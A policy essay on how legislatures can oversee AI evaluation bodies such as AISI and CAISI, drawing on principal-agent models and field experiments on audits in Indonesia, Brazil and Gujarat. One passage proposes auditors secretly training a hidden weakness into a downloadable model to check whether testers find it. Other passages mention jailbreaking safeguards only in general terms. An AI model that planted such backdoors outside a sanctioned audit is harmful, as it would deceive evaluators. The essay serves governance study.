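Outsiders can test an AI model after its release. If an evaluation body reported that it had found no way past a chatbot's safeguards, and a student then found one in an afternoon, a legislative committee would have good reason to question the body. This alarm comes late and doesn't prove that the original test was half-hearted, since good testers miss things. A second government body that tested the same model before release would come closer to being a verifier. But it would usually need access from the same developer, so it might have the same reasons to be lenient.

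### Whistleblowers and publication duties

The staff of an evaluation body know about abandoned tests and softened findings. Without a safe way to report them, an employee may have to risk their career or break confidentiality rules to speak up. That makes complaints rare but fairly credible, because few people would do either over something trivial.

A protected whistleblower channel makes complaining less risky for employees, so more of them complain. If the channel raises the chance that a committee hears about dropped tests from 2% to 25%, and the penalty is 50, then the expected penalty for dropping the tests rises from 1 to 12.5. That is more than the 10 the body would gain. But overseers also hear more weak complaints and private grievances, so the channel needs someone who can check them, such as an official entitled to read the body's confidential records and interview its staff.

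Even a good reporting channel would miss some kinds of drift. Testers might well report a minister who ordered them to suppress a finding, or a manager who softened one to please a developer. They have much less reason to report that everyone is neglecting dull tests in favour of interesting research, because they prefer the research themselves. Anonymity is also hard to protect in an organisation as small as CAISI, where only two or three people may have worked on a given test.

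A duty to publish gives outsiders information they can use to spot problems and complain about them. The duty need not cover dangerous details. An evaluation body could list the AI models it has tested, the kinds of test it ran and the date of each report, while keeping the methods of attack secret. A university researcher could then notice that the biological tests had stopped, without knowing how to carry one out.

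A fixed schedule would also make a gap in publication more informative. When CAISI's assessments stopped appearing in June 2026, outsiders could see the gap but could not say the centre had broken a promise. If the law required a report every quarter, a missing report would be a breach, and a committee could demand an explanation without first needing a leak.

If an evaluation body had to publish how many tests it ran, it might run more tests and make each one shorter, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Publishing the hours spent on each test would make the shorter tests easier to notice, though staff could still inflate the hours.

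### Controls set in advance

Legislators can also set an agency's procedures in advance, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast recommended. Lupia and McCubbins added that legislators can learn something about an agency's motives from its willingness to follow a laborious procedure. Under America's Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must announce its intention, invite comments and then open a draft to criticism. An agency that goes to this trouble presumably wants a substantial change, so legislators know the proposal is worth examining.

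Congress can make it even harder for an agency to act. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to set testing requirements for a chemical before it could write a rule to regulate it. If such requirements are too burdensome, the agency may do nothing, which defeats the purpose of delegating the task. This suggests making it hard for an evaluation body to drop an old kind of test but easy to start a new one, so that it can keep up with the technology.

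Reporting duties require an agency to tell legislators things it might prefer to keep quiet, and they work better if someone can check the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921 as the General Accounting Office, audits agencies and investigates them at the request of members of Congress. Lupia and McCubbins describe it as one of the verifiers that legislators have built for themselves. Such an auditor would need technical staff and access to secret results to verify an evaluation body's reports.

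If appointment rules let legislators help choose a director who shares their preferences, they can put more trust in what the director tells them. Legislators may also require certain qualifications, set a fixed term, or make the executive give reasons for dismissing someone. Lupia and McCubbins warn against relying on selection alone, because legislators may misjudge the person. A fixed term also protects bad directors. It would have made it harder for the White House to remove CAISI's new director in April 2026, but it would make it equally hard to remove a director who let developers edit reports.

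A *sunset clause* ends an agency or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the earlier example of veto points without an override, the body could stay at 8 on the scale of secrecy because the president would veto a return to the legislature's preferred 4. With a sunset clause, the body closes if no bill passes. If the president prefers a body at 4 to no body, the legislature can pass a bill renewing it at 4 and the president will sign.

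The same clause can work against the legislature. If the president would rather close the body than accept anything below 7, the legislature has to offer 7 or lose the body. A sunset clause therefore helps whichever side minds closure less. This is a risk for an evaluation body whose findings embarrass the executive, since the executive may be happy to let the body expire. A law could avoid this by letting only particular powers expire, such as the power to keep findings secret, and leaving the body in place.

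### Tight control and expertise

Close control can leave a legislature with an obedient agency that lacks expertise. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modelled why officials become experts. They assumed that some officials care about policy ("zealots") and others care only about pay ("slackers"), that learning the job takes effort, and that experienced officials could earn more elsewhere. In the model, the legislature chooses how much discretion to give each official, meaning how wide a range of decisions to leave open, but it cannot offer bonuses for expertise.

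Slackers never learn the job in this model, because expertise earns them nothing and they leave for better pay. Zealots may learn it, if expertise gives them a chance to shape policy. In a simplified form of Gailmard and Patty's condition, a zealot invests in expertise if:

A + ρ × (B − W) ≥ c

c is the cost of becoming an expert, and A is the immediate benefit, to someone who cares about policy, of making better-informed decisions. B is the later benefit of staying and using wider discretion, compared with handing the job to a newcomer. W is the pay the official gives up by staying, and ρ is the chance of keeping the job.

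Suppose c is 5, A is 2, B is 7 and W is 2. With a 90% chance of keeping the job, the left side is 2 + 0.9 × 5, or 6.5, which is more than c, so the zealot invests. If the chance falls to 50%, the left side is 4.5 and the zealot does not invest. The zealot also does not invest if the chance stays at 90% but tighter rules reduce B from 7 to 4, because the left side is then 3.8. A legislature that expects officials to lack expertise has no reason to give them discretion, so the agency ends up with clerks who carry out fixed instructions and soon leave.

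Gailmard and Patty concluded that a legislature can have "politicized competence or none at all". It can't have neutral experts, because the discretion that motivates zealots to learn the job also lets them move policy towards their own views. This conclusion depends on the zealots and the legislature disagreeing to some degree over policy. If they wanted exactly the same thing, the zealots would learn the job and use their knowledge as the legislature wished. Where a task involves little uncertainty, a legislature may sensibly prefer clerks.

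Few tasks involve as much uncertainty as testing new AI systems, so clerks would do it badly. But the model fits AI testers imperfectly, because it concerns expertise that is worth more inside the agency than outside, such as knowledge of its records and policy process. AI companies pay well for people who can break an AI system's safeguards, so testers have good reasons to acquire that skill whatever discretion they have. Keeping them is the harder problem for an evaluation body. W is large for a tester with an offer from a developer, so B has to be large too, which requires interesting work and a real say in what to test.

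Gailmard and Patty's argument does not count against all monitoring, because their model covers discretion and job security and gives the legislature no way to punish officials for bad results. A committee can have an auditor check whether testers reported their results honestly and still leave them all the discretion that keeps experts in the job. Dictating every test would take that discretion away.

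### When openness encourages conformity

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) found that a principal gains from seeing the consequences of an expert's decision but can lose by seeing the decision itself. He studied experts who care about their reputation for ability and whose pay can't be tied to results. By contrast, Bengt Holmstrom showed in 1979 that if rewards can depend on whatever the principal sees, more information about an agent's effort never hurts the principal.

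In an AI-testing version of Prat's main example, half of all AI models are dangerous, and a tester has to report whether a given one is. Half of all testers are good, but nobody knows which ones, including the testers themselves. A good tester always sees a warning sign if the model is dangerous, and sees a false one half the time if it is safe. A poor tester sees a warning sign half the time in either case.

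Suppose the overseers later learn only whether the report was right. A correct report then improves the tester's reputation and a wrong one damages it, so the tester does best by reporting honestly. Good testers are right three-quarters of the time and poor ones half the time, so reports are right five-eighths of the time overall.

If the overseers also see what the report said, they know that a tester who called a dangerous AI model safe is a poor one, because a good tester would have seen the warning. A tester who called a safe model dangerous could be good or poor, so that mistake doesn't hurt the tester's reputation. A tester who has seen no warning therefore does better to report danger anyway, and testers stop reporting honestly. In the equilibrium Prat describes, they give the same report whatever they see. They are right half the time instead of 5/8 of the time, and the overseers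 learn nothing about which testers are good.

In another field, testers might protect their reputations by reporting that they found nothing, depending on which report people associate with ability. The damage also depends on how much better good testers are at recognising one kind of model than the other. If good testers in the example could recognise a safe AI model at least 75% of the time, testers would still report honestly, and the reports would help overseers identify the good testers.

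Prat found that experts are more likely to conform when consequences are harder to see, since only the fear of being proved wrong deters them. If an evaluation body warns of a danger and the developer fixes it before any harm occurs, overseers may never learn whether the warning was justified. Testers whose reports are published immediately may then write what a competent tester would be expected to find, rather than what they found.

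Prat concluded that governments should not reveal decisions before people can observe the consequences. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, does not give citizens a right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. Prat also pointed to a finding that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professionals monitored the pension funds more closely. This finding fits his theory but has other possible explanations.

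For an evaluation body, the argument supports delay more than permanent secrecy. The body could record each tester's judgement when it is made and release it after the developer has fixed the flaw and outsiders have had time to try the AI model themselves. Overseers would find it hard to keep a promise to wait, because they always gain by looking once the tester has reported. A release date fixed in law would make the promise more believable. The argument also gives overseers no reason to hide how long a test took or which tests a body ran, because those facts reveal testers' effort, whereas conformity affects their judgement.

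### Several overseers

Adding overseers does not necessarily increase oversight. In Gailmard's model of multiple principals, two legislative committees can each pay for an audit of the same agency, and both learn what either audit finds. Each committee would therefore like the other to pay, so there may be too little auditing even if they agree completely about what the agency should do.

Suppose that uncovering a problem at an evaluation body is worth 10 to each of two committees, and that an audit has a 60% chance of uncovering it. The audit costs 7, but each committee expects a benefit of only 6, so neither pays for it, even though their combined expected benefit of 12 exceeds the cost. A worthwhile audit can therefore go undone without either committee being careless.

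Gailmard also showed that better audits can make matters worse. Suppose an audit costs only 2.3. If each audit has a 60% chance of success, both committees pay for one, because a second audit raises the chance of finding the problem from 60% to 84%, which is worth 2.4 to the committee that adds it. If a better technique raises each audit's chance of success to 70%, a second audit adds only 21 percentage points, worth 2.1, so one committee stops auditing. The chance of finding the problem falls from 84% to 70%, and the committees' combined benefit, after audit costs, falls from 12.2 to 11.7.

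Committees do have some private reasons to investigate, and Gailmard's model includes them. A legislator who exposes waste gets publicity that colleagues cannot share. This probably encourages dramatic hearings more than patient technical work, since reading test records rarely attracts publicity. Two Commons committees sent letters about AISI within three days of each other in September 2026, so neither was waiting for the other. But letters take little effort, and free-riding is a bigger danger with expensive work, such as hiring experts to check whether AISI's tests are any good.

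Agencies also gain freedom when their overseers disagree. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that American intelligence agencies "forum shop", taking a matter to whichever overseer is likely to give the answer they want. After each scandal, politicians call for another oversight body, which in Gibson's view gives the existing ones another excuse to leave the work to someone else. Evaluation bodies, like intelligence agencies, do much of their work in secret, so an overseer often cannot tell what they have told the others.

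A legislature could give one committee the lead in monitoring an evaluation body and pay for its audits from a common budget, so that committees would have no reason to wait for one another to act. But a developer or minister who wanted the body to avoid scrutiny would have only one committee to win over.

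## Field experiments on audits, oversight and publicity

An agency should stay closer to its mandate if its overseers are likely to catch it straying and can penalize it. Researchers have tested versions of this idea by randomly choosing which villages, towns or factories would face closer scrutiny. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike in most other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the scrutiny. There are far too few AI evaluation bodies for such an experiment, so the evidence comes from people who build roads, run towns and measure pollution. Its value here depends on how closely their situation resembles that of an AI tester who needs a developer's permission to test.

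### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to use government grants, typically about $8,800, to surface dirt roads. In each village, a committee bought the materials, hired workers and reported what it had spent. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose 283 of the villages to be told, before construction started, that the agency would definitely audit them. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

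To measure corruption, he sent engineers to all the villages, audited or not. They dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about pay. Some material is lost even in honest construction, so the team built four short roads of its own to find out how much. He counted the gap between the engineers' estimate of a road's cost and the village's accounts as missing money.

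About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages without a promised audit, and about 19% in villages that expected one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so chance alone could easily move the estimate by four or five points. Including culverts and other small works raised the estimate to 9.1 points, while one alternative calculation for the roads alone lowered it to 4.8. Olken's overall estimate was that audits reduced missing spending by about eight points, or roughly 30%. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors made.

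Even so, almost a fifth of the money disappeared in villages that were certain to face an audit. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly in the paperwork, such as missing receipts or an unwritten tender, and the auditors seldom had proof of theft. Guaranteeing an audit therefore did not make a punishable finding certain. A legislature could have the same problem with an evaluation body, since an inspector might visit every year and find complete records of cursory tests.

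The audits may also have shifted some corruption into hiring. Auditors did not check who got the jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others (standard error 6). Olken suspected that nepotism was replacing theft, although committees might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Similarly, if an auditor checked only the hours an evaluation body spent on each test, the body could keep the hours up and give the hardest models to its least experienced staff.

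### When villagers did the monitoring

Olken also tried to involve the public more. In about two-thirds of the villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which the committee explained its spending. Half of those villages also received anonymous comment forms, and a member of the team read a summary of the replies aloud at the meeting. The invitations alone raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

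Invitations helped villagers protect their own wages, reducing missing labour spending by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the calculation. They had no effect on missing materials spending, though materials took up far more of the budget. Olken's explanation is that someone cheated out of a day's pay has a personal reason to object, while a thin layer of gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can leave the complaining to others. Lack of information probably doesn't explain the difference, because villagers' suspicions matched overpricing of materials more closely than they matched missing wages.

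The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. When schools sent them home with children, missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 points, though some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending did not fall and the comments were more favourable, apparently because officials had given the forms to their friends. An evaluation body that invites outside comment should therefore not choose the commenters itself.

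For most of the public, a neglected safety test is more like missing gravel than missing wages. These results make it unlikely that wider consultation could replace a professional auditor, though it might help one.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has used a public lottery to choose municipalities for audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks checking how the municipality used federal money. The comptroller then publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors, the police and the local legislature.

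The lottery chose some municipalities more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare those undergoing their first audit with those that had been audited before. The paper used audits from July 2006 to March 2013 and counted the irregularities that the comptroller classed as moderate or severe. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a previous audit. A past audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, about 20% more likely.

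The 8% measures a narrower effect than Olken's 30%. Both groups of Brazilian municipalities faced the same risk of a future audit, so comparing them shows only the lasting effect of a past audit. It leaves out any deterrent effect the lottery had on all municipalities. An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring that deterrent effect. In May 2009, the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of their purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

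Audits may stay effective longer if they are unpredictable. In Puerto Rico, audit reports released just before an election reduced municipal corruption, but the improvement faded in later rounds. Brazilian mayors could not predict their audits, partly because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year. If a committee examined an evaluation body's records at the same time every year, the body's staff would know when to expect it.

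Brazil's audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poorly stored medical equipment. This is discouraging because an evaluation body is much more likely to do careless work than to steal. A mayor who is more likely to be caught can steal less, but an office that works badly may not know how to improve. However, the Brazilian category covers mostly administrative lapses, and a skilled tester who cuts corners presumably knows how to do the work properly.

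### Checking the checkers in Gujarat

The closest experimental parallel to AI evaluation comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who wanted more work had a reason to be lenient, much as an evaluation body has a reason to please developers.

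The system already had rules to prevent this. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

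The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of the 473 plants in the sample, all around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 were chosen at random to come under the new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.

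Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure the researchers called a back-check. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually about ten days later and without warning. The colleges had nothing to gain by pleasing the plants, because the rules barred them from auditing plants of this type. Auditors knew that back-checks could happen but not where.

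In the second year, accuracy also affected pay. For each pollutant, the researchers took the auditor's reading minus the back-check reading and divided it by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged the results for water pollutants and for air pollutants, and then combined the two:

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero, and one who underreported pollution scored below zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

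Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

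The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points (standard error 4), or about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform probably did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. The auditors' particle readings still clustered under the limit more than the engineers' did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

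Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

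Duflo and colleagues traced this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where someone was likely to act on them. This is a bad sign for CAISI, because nobody has a legal duty to act on its findings.

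### Applying the Gujarat design to AI testing

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this change over time is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. The researchers argue that the reforms depended on one another. Without back-checks, plants could have bribed well-paid auditors. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. If the fee had been too low, even randomly assigned auditors would have skipped measurements.

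| Reform in Gujarat | Problem it addressed | Possible equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery assigns the auditor | Plants could shop for a lenient auditor | A law guarantees access, and someone other than the developer chooses the testers |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Auditors depended on plants for income | Public funding that does not depend on developers' goodwill |
| Surprise back-checks of 20% of readings | Nobody verified the auditors' work | A second team repeats a random sample of tests on the same version of the model |
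| Bonus for accuracy | Honest auditors earned no more than dishonest ones | Rewards for finding flaws that overseers already know about |

AISI and CAISI already have public funding, so their staff have less reason to please developers than Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants they audited. But they depend more on each developer in another way, because an auditor who lost one plant could look for another.

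Back-checks would be the most useful part of the design to copy and also the hardest. A second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect a similar result. Testing an AI system is more like a search, in which even good testers miss things, so one disagreement between testers shows very little about the quality of the first test.

A pattern of disagreements could show more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that second teams find 20 serious flaws. A thorough first team that normally finds 70% of such flaws would have missed about 6, and a half-hearted team that finds 35% would have missed about 13. A thorough team would be very unlikely to miss 13 by bad luck. But a small evaluation body might take years to build such a record.

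Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. With AI, an auditor could take a model that anyone can download, train a hidden weakness into it and secretly add it to the models awaiting tests. The auditor would then know what a good team ought to find and would not need a developer's permission. However, testers might recognise the planted model and try harder than usual.

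### Giving politicians better information

Even a good audit is useful only if someone uses it. Raffler (2022) worked with the Ugandan government on an experiment across 260 local governments, testing whether elected councillors would oversee local officials better if oversight took less effort. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Budget Transparency and Political Oversight in Uganda*, councillors received detailed figures on budgets and spending in their own area and training in government rules and procedures.

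Raffler found that when oversight became easier, politicians monitored officials more and public services improved, though not under all conditions. Picot reports in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the councillors often had limited control over the officials they were supposed to supervise. Politicians may therefore neglect their job (forum drift) simply because they don't know the rules or can't make sense of the accounts.

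A parliamentary committee overseeing AI testing has the same problem, but worse. It would need a list of tests and hours, and also a specialist to explain what figures are normal. Uganda's results make such help seem worth trying. But a councillor can go and look for a new road that the council says it paid for, while an MP has no comparable way to check that AISI spent 40 hours testing a model.

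### Publicity and elections

Brazil's comptroller chose places to audit by lottery. Ferraz and Finan (2008) compared places whose audits were published before the 2004 elections with places that had no published audit by then. Voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption, especially where local radio could spread the news, and rewarded mayors with clean reports.

Later experiments were much less encouraging. In the first round of Metaketa, a set of coordinated trials in several countries, researchers gave voters information about politicians' performance before elections (Dunning et al., 2019). On average, the information had little or no effect on how people voted. These trials are a better guide to the effect of a typical information campaign because they used similar designs in different places and the researchers agreed on the analysis beforehand.

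The two sets of results need not contradict each other. An official body produced the Brazilian audits, local radio discussed them, and rival candidates used them in their campaigns, whereas a voter who privately receives a leaflet doesn't know whether anyone else has read it. Timing may also matter. EGAP's *Brief 48*, on another Ugandan study, argues that publishing politicians' performance works better early in the electoral cycle, when they still have time to improve and challengers have time to decide to run. It adds that the seat must not be too safe.

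Publicity can also influence officials without changing how people vote. Avis and colleagues found that in municipalities with local media, corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbour that the comptroller audited. Mayors seem to have learned from the news that their own risk was higher than they had thought. In their model, fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the total fall in corruption, far more than fear of losing an election. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it is consistent with the increase in legal action that followed audits.

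Few people vote on AI testing, so the more relevant lesson from Brazil for an evaluation body is that published findings affect officials elsewhere who might be audited next. If an auditor published a critical report on AISI's records, staff at Canada's institute might start keeping better records, but only if they expected their own to be inspected too.

### Monitors with their own agenda

All these designs need a monitor who has the right goals. In Pakistan, Bandiera and co-authors (2021) studied officials who bought routine supplies for government offices and needed another official to approve their spending. When the researchers gave some buyers more freedom from this control, those buyers paid lower prices, and the effect was largest where the approving official tended to delay purchases.

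An evaluation body could face the same difficulty with ministers. Suppose a minister has to approve every finding before the body publishes it. If she wants accurate warnings, she might catch a report that reveals too much about an attack. But if she mainly wants to avoid embarrassing a developer that has promised to invest in her country, she will delay the most important reports, and the body would do better without the approval requirement. Before adding a layer of control, a legislature should ask what the new controller would gain if the body reported few problems.

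### Countable outcomes and real penalties

These experiments succeeded partly because the researchers had something they could measure. Olken could compare a road with its accounts, and the engineers in Gujarat could compare two readings from the same chimney. But nobody knows how many flaws an AI model has, so researchers cannot calculate what share of them an evaluation team missed.

Olken's auditors also scored each village's paperwork, and a score one standard deviation better was associated with about 5.5 percentage points less missing money. The lottery didn't determine the quality of the paperwork, so this correlation may only reflect honest committees keeping better records. It still suggests that auditors can learn something from records even when they can't measure the outcome. For an AI test, the useful records would include logs of attempted attacks, hours worked and successive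 drafts of the report.

The penalties in some of these studies were also much heavier than anything an evaluation body faces. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off. In Brazil, courts convicted more than 400 mayors of misconduct in 2009, and a conviction meant a ban from public office for at least five years. Indonesian villages are a closer match, because prosecutions there were rare and officials mostly risked public embarrassment. Audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, so embarrassment evidently can deter people, but it works best on those who will soon need the public's approval.

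Audits may also have had larger effects in these experiments than they would in AI testing, because corruption was widespread in the villages and among the Gujarat auditors, which left much room for improvement. There is no comparable evidence of dishonesty at AISI or CAISI. Audits of a conscientious body might find little to correct and still take up its testers' time.

The experiments also do not show what happens when the same people check one another for a decade. Olken warned that villages and auditors might in time develop relationships that made bribery easier, and Duflo and colleagues worried that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors. Both risks are greater in AI testing because there are so few experts that a back-checker may be a former colleague of the tester or a future employee of the developer.

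An evaluation body could run an experiment on itself by telling a random half of its test teams that a second team would repeat their work. It could then compare how often each half found a serious flaw. If telling teams this raised the rate from 50% to 70%, the body would need about 90 tests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is a lot for an organisation of AISI's size, but several countries' institutes could pool their results.

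## Statistical studies of legislative control over agencies

Researchers who study national agencies mostly have to work from records, because legislatures don't choose at random which agencies to question. They compare years, committees or agencies, and look for changes in an agency's work when its overseers change or intervene. Nearly all of this research is about the US Congress, which is more independent of the executive than the British Parliament is.

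### The Federal Trade Commission

The most disputed case is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for competition and consumer protection. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people thought it was out of control. Senators criticised it at hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial projects and curbed its powers.

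Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, argued that Congress systematically influenced the FTC's decisions. They had presented the evidence to general readers a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. They measured senators' preferences using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Weingast and Moran then compared the ratings of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the kinds of cases the agency brought from 1964 to 1976.

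If the FTC followed its overseers, a more liberal subcommittee should have led to more cases under new consumer laws and fewer under old ones. As predicted, the share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit, was higher when the subcommittee and its chairman were rated more liberal. The share under older laws, such as one protecting small businesses, was lower.

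According to this account, the trouble in 1979 began in the Senate. After the 1976 election, the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its ratings then fell much faster than those of the whole Senate.

| | ADA rating in 1977 | ADA rating in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate average | 46 | 38 |
| Subcommittee average | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |

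The FTC was still pursuing many cases that the old subcommittee had encouraged. The agency's new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee. Weingast and Moran concluded that, in the hearings, a new group of overseers was reversing the previous group's policy.

If they are right, an agency can obey its overseers and still not serve the legislature as a whole. For most of the decade before 1977, the FTC's subcommittee was well to the left of the Senate, so giving it more control could have moved the agency further from the Senate. But the caseload estimates stop in 1976, before the subcommittee changed, so they cannot show whether the FTC's cases shifted to match the new members' views. The anger at the 1979 hearings suggests that the cases had not shifted very far two years after the change.

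### Moe's objections

Terry Moe criticized the FTC research in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a page of anonymous student notes, he thought it exaggerated Congress's role by leaving out President Nixon. For years, politicians had used the FTC mainly to give jobs to their supporters. After consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's group published a damning report, Nixon appointed two chairmen in succession who dismissed many of these supporters and turned the FTC into an active consumer agency. Congress went along, though some members were sorry to lose the jobs.

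*Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* also links the change to Nixon's appointees, but adds a critical report from the American Bar Association, encouragement from Congress and a helpful Supreme Court decision. Because so many causes were at work in the same few years, a correlation between senators' ratings and the FTC's cases cannot show how much the senators contributed. The estimates leave out the period when the subcommittee and the agency's leaders wanted different things, which would be the best test of the senators' influence.

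Moe also doubted that Congress could carry out its threats. A subcommittee may threaten an agency with a new law, but the rest of Congress can rewrite the bill. Moe warned that the final version might bear "very little resemblance" to the original threat (quoted in Feinstein). An agency that expects a mild compromise has little reason to give in. The argument continued until at least 1986 in the journal that had published the original paper, with Muris's comment, *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and a reply from Weingast and Moran.

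### Telling control from neglect

Critics of Congress had cited its rare and superficial hearings as proof that agencies did as they liked. Weingast and Moran replied that rare hearings were equally consistent with firm control. They saw hearings mainly as a punishment for agencies that strayed from what Congress wanted, so the more effective the threat of a hearing was, the fewer hearings Congress would need to hold. Even without hearings, committees could influence budgets and appointments, and their staff could monitor agencies informally.

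This reply is logically sound, but it makes a legislature's silence almost useless as evidence. If a parliamentary committee said nothing about AISI for a year, AISI might be doing exactly what the members wanted, or the members might have no idea what it was doing. Researchers cannot tell which by counting hearings. They need to see whether an agency behaves differently after a hearing than it would have without one.

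Feinstein studied 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. More than four-fifths came from inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to government departments, and the rest from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and newspaper editorials. For each criticism, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on that agency and subject within a year, and whether the same kind of criticism reappeared in the year after that.

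His main example shows why a simple comparison would mislead. In 2002 an inspector general criticised the American road safety agency's work on a new law about dangerous tyres, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month.

| Problem | Criticised by legislators at the hearing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No database of reported defects | Yes | First phase finished later that year |
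| Overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings | Yes | Still unfinished in 2004 |
| No peer review of decisions about recalls | No | Agency responded without pressure from Congress |
| Cost overruns | No | Still a problem in 2004 |

Peer review was easier to introduce than a technical rule that affected every carmaker, so Feinstein paired each criticism that led to a hearing with one that did not, choosing both from the same two-year Congress and subject category. He also matched the pairs as closely as he could on nine other characteristics, including press attention and the political distance between agency and committee.

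Criticisms recurred in 33.3% of cases after a hearing and 40.9% without one. Feinstein reports this gap of 7.6 percentage points as an 18.5% reduction. For the most politically charged criticisms, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the margin of error included zero.

These are the best figures available on whether hearings work, but they have two weaknesses. Committees may pick problems that an agency is already close to solving, and no list of characteristics can fully capture that. Feinstein also measured whether critics repeated their criticisms. If inspectors moved on to other subjects once Congress took an interest, a hearing would seem to have fixed a problem that was still there.

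Every case in the data also began with a published criticism, which a test dropped in secret would not attract.

### Appointments, budgets and statutes

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, compared several tools of political control by tracking the output of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan administrations. All seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had the most influence, while budget changes, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations mattered less.

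This is evidence of political control, but only partly of legislative control. The Senate can reject nominees for many senior posts, but the president chooses them, so the executive mainly controls the strongest tool. The ranking of the tools is also less certain than the finding that agencies respond. A new administration tends to change an agency's leaders, budget and instructions at around the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change produced the effect. Ronald Reagan's arrival was also an unusually sharp change of direction, and appointments may matter less when a president resembles the previous one.

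Measures of output would also miss the change if a new director let an evaluation body's testers stop sooner but kept up the number of reports. Appointments can move an agency towards its mandate or away from it, so their power does not reassure a legislature whose executive wants fewer embarrassing findings.

### When committees hold hearings

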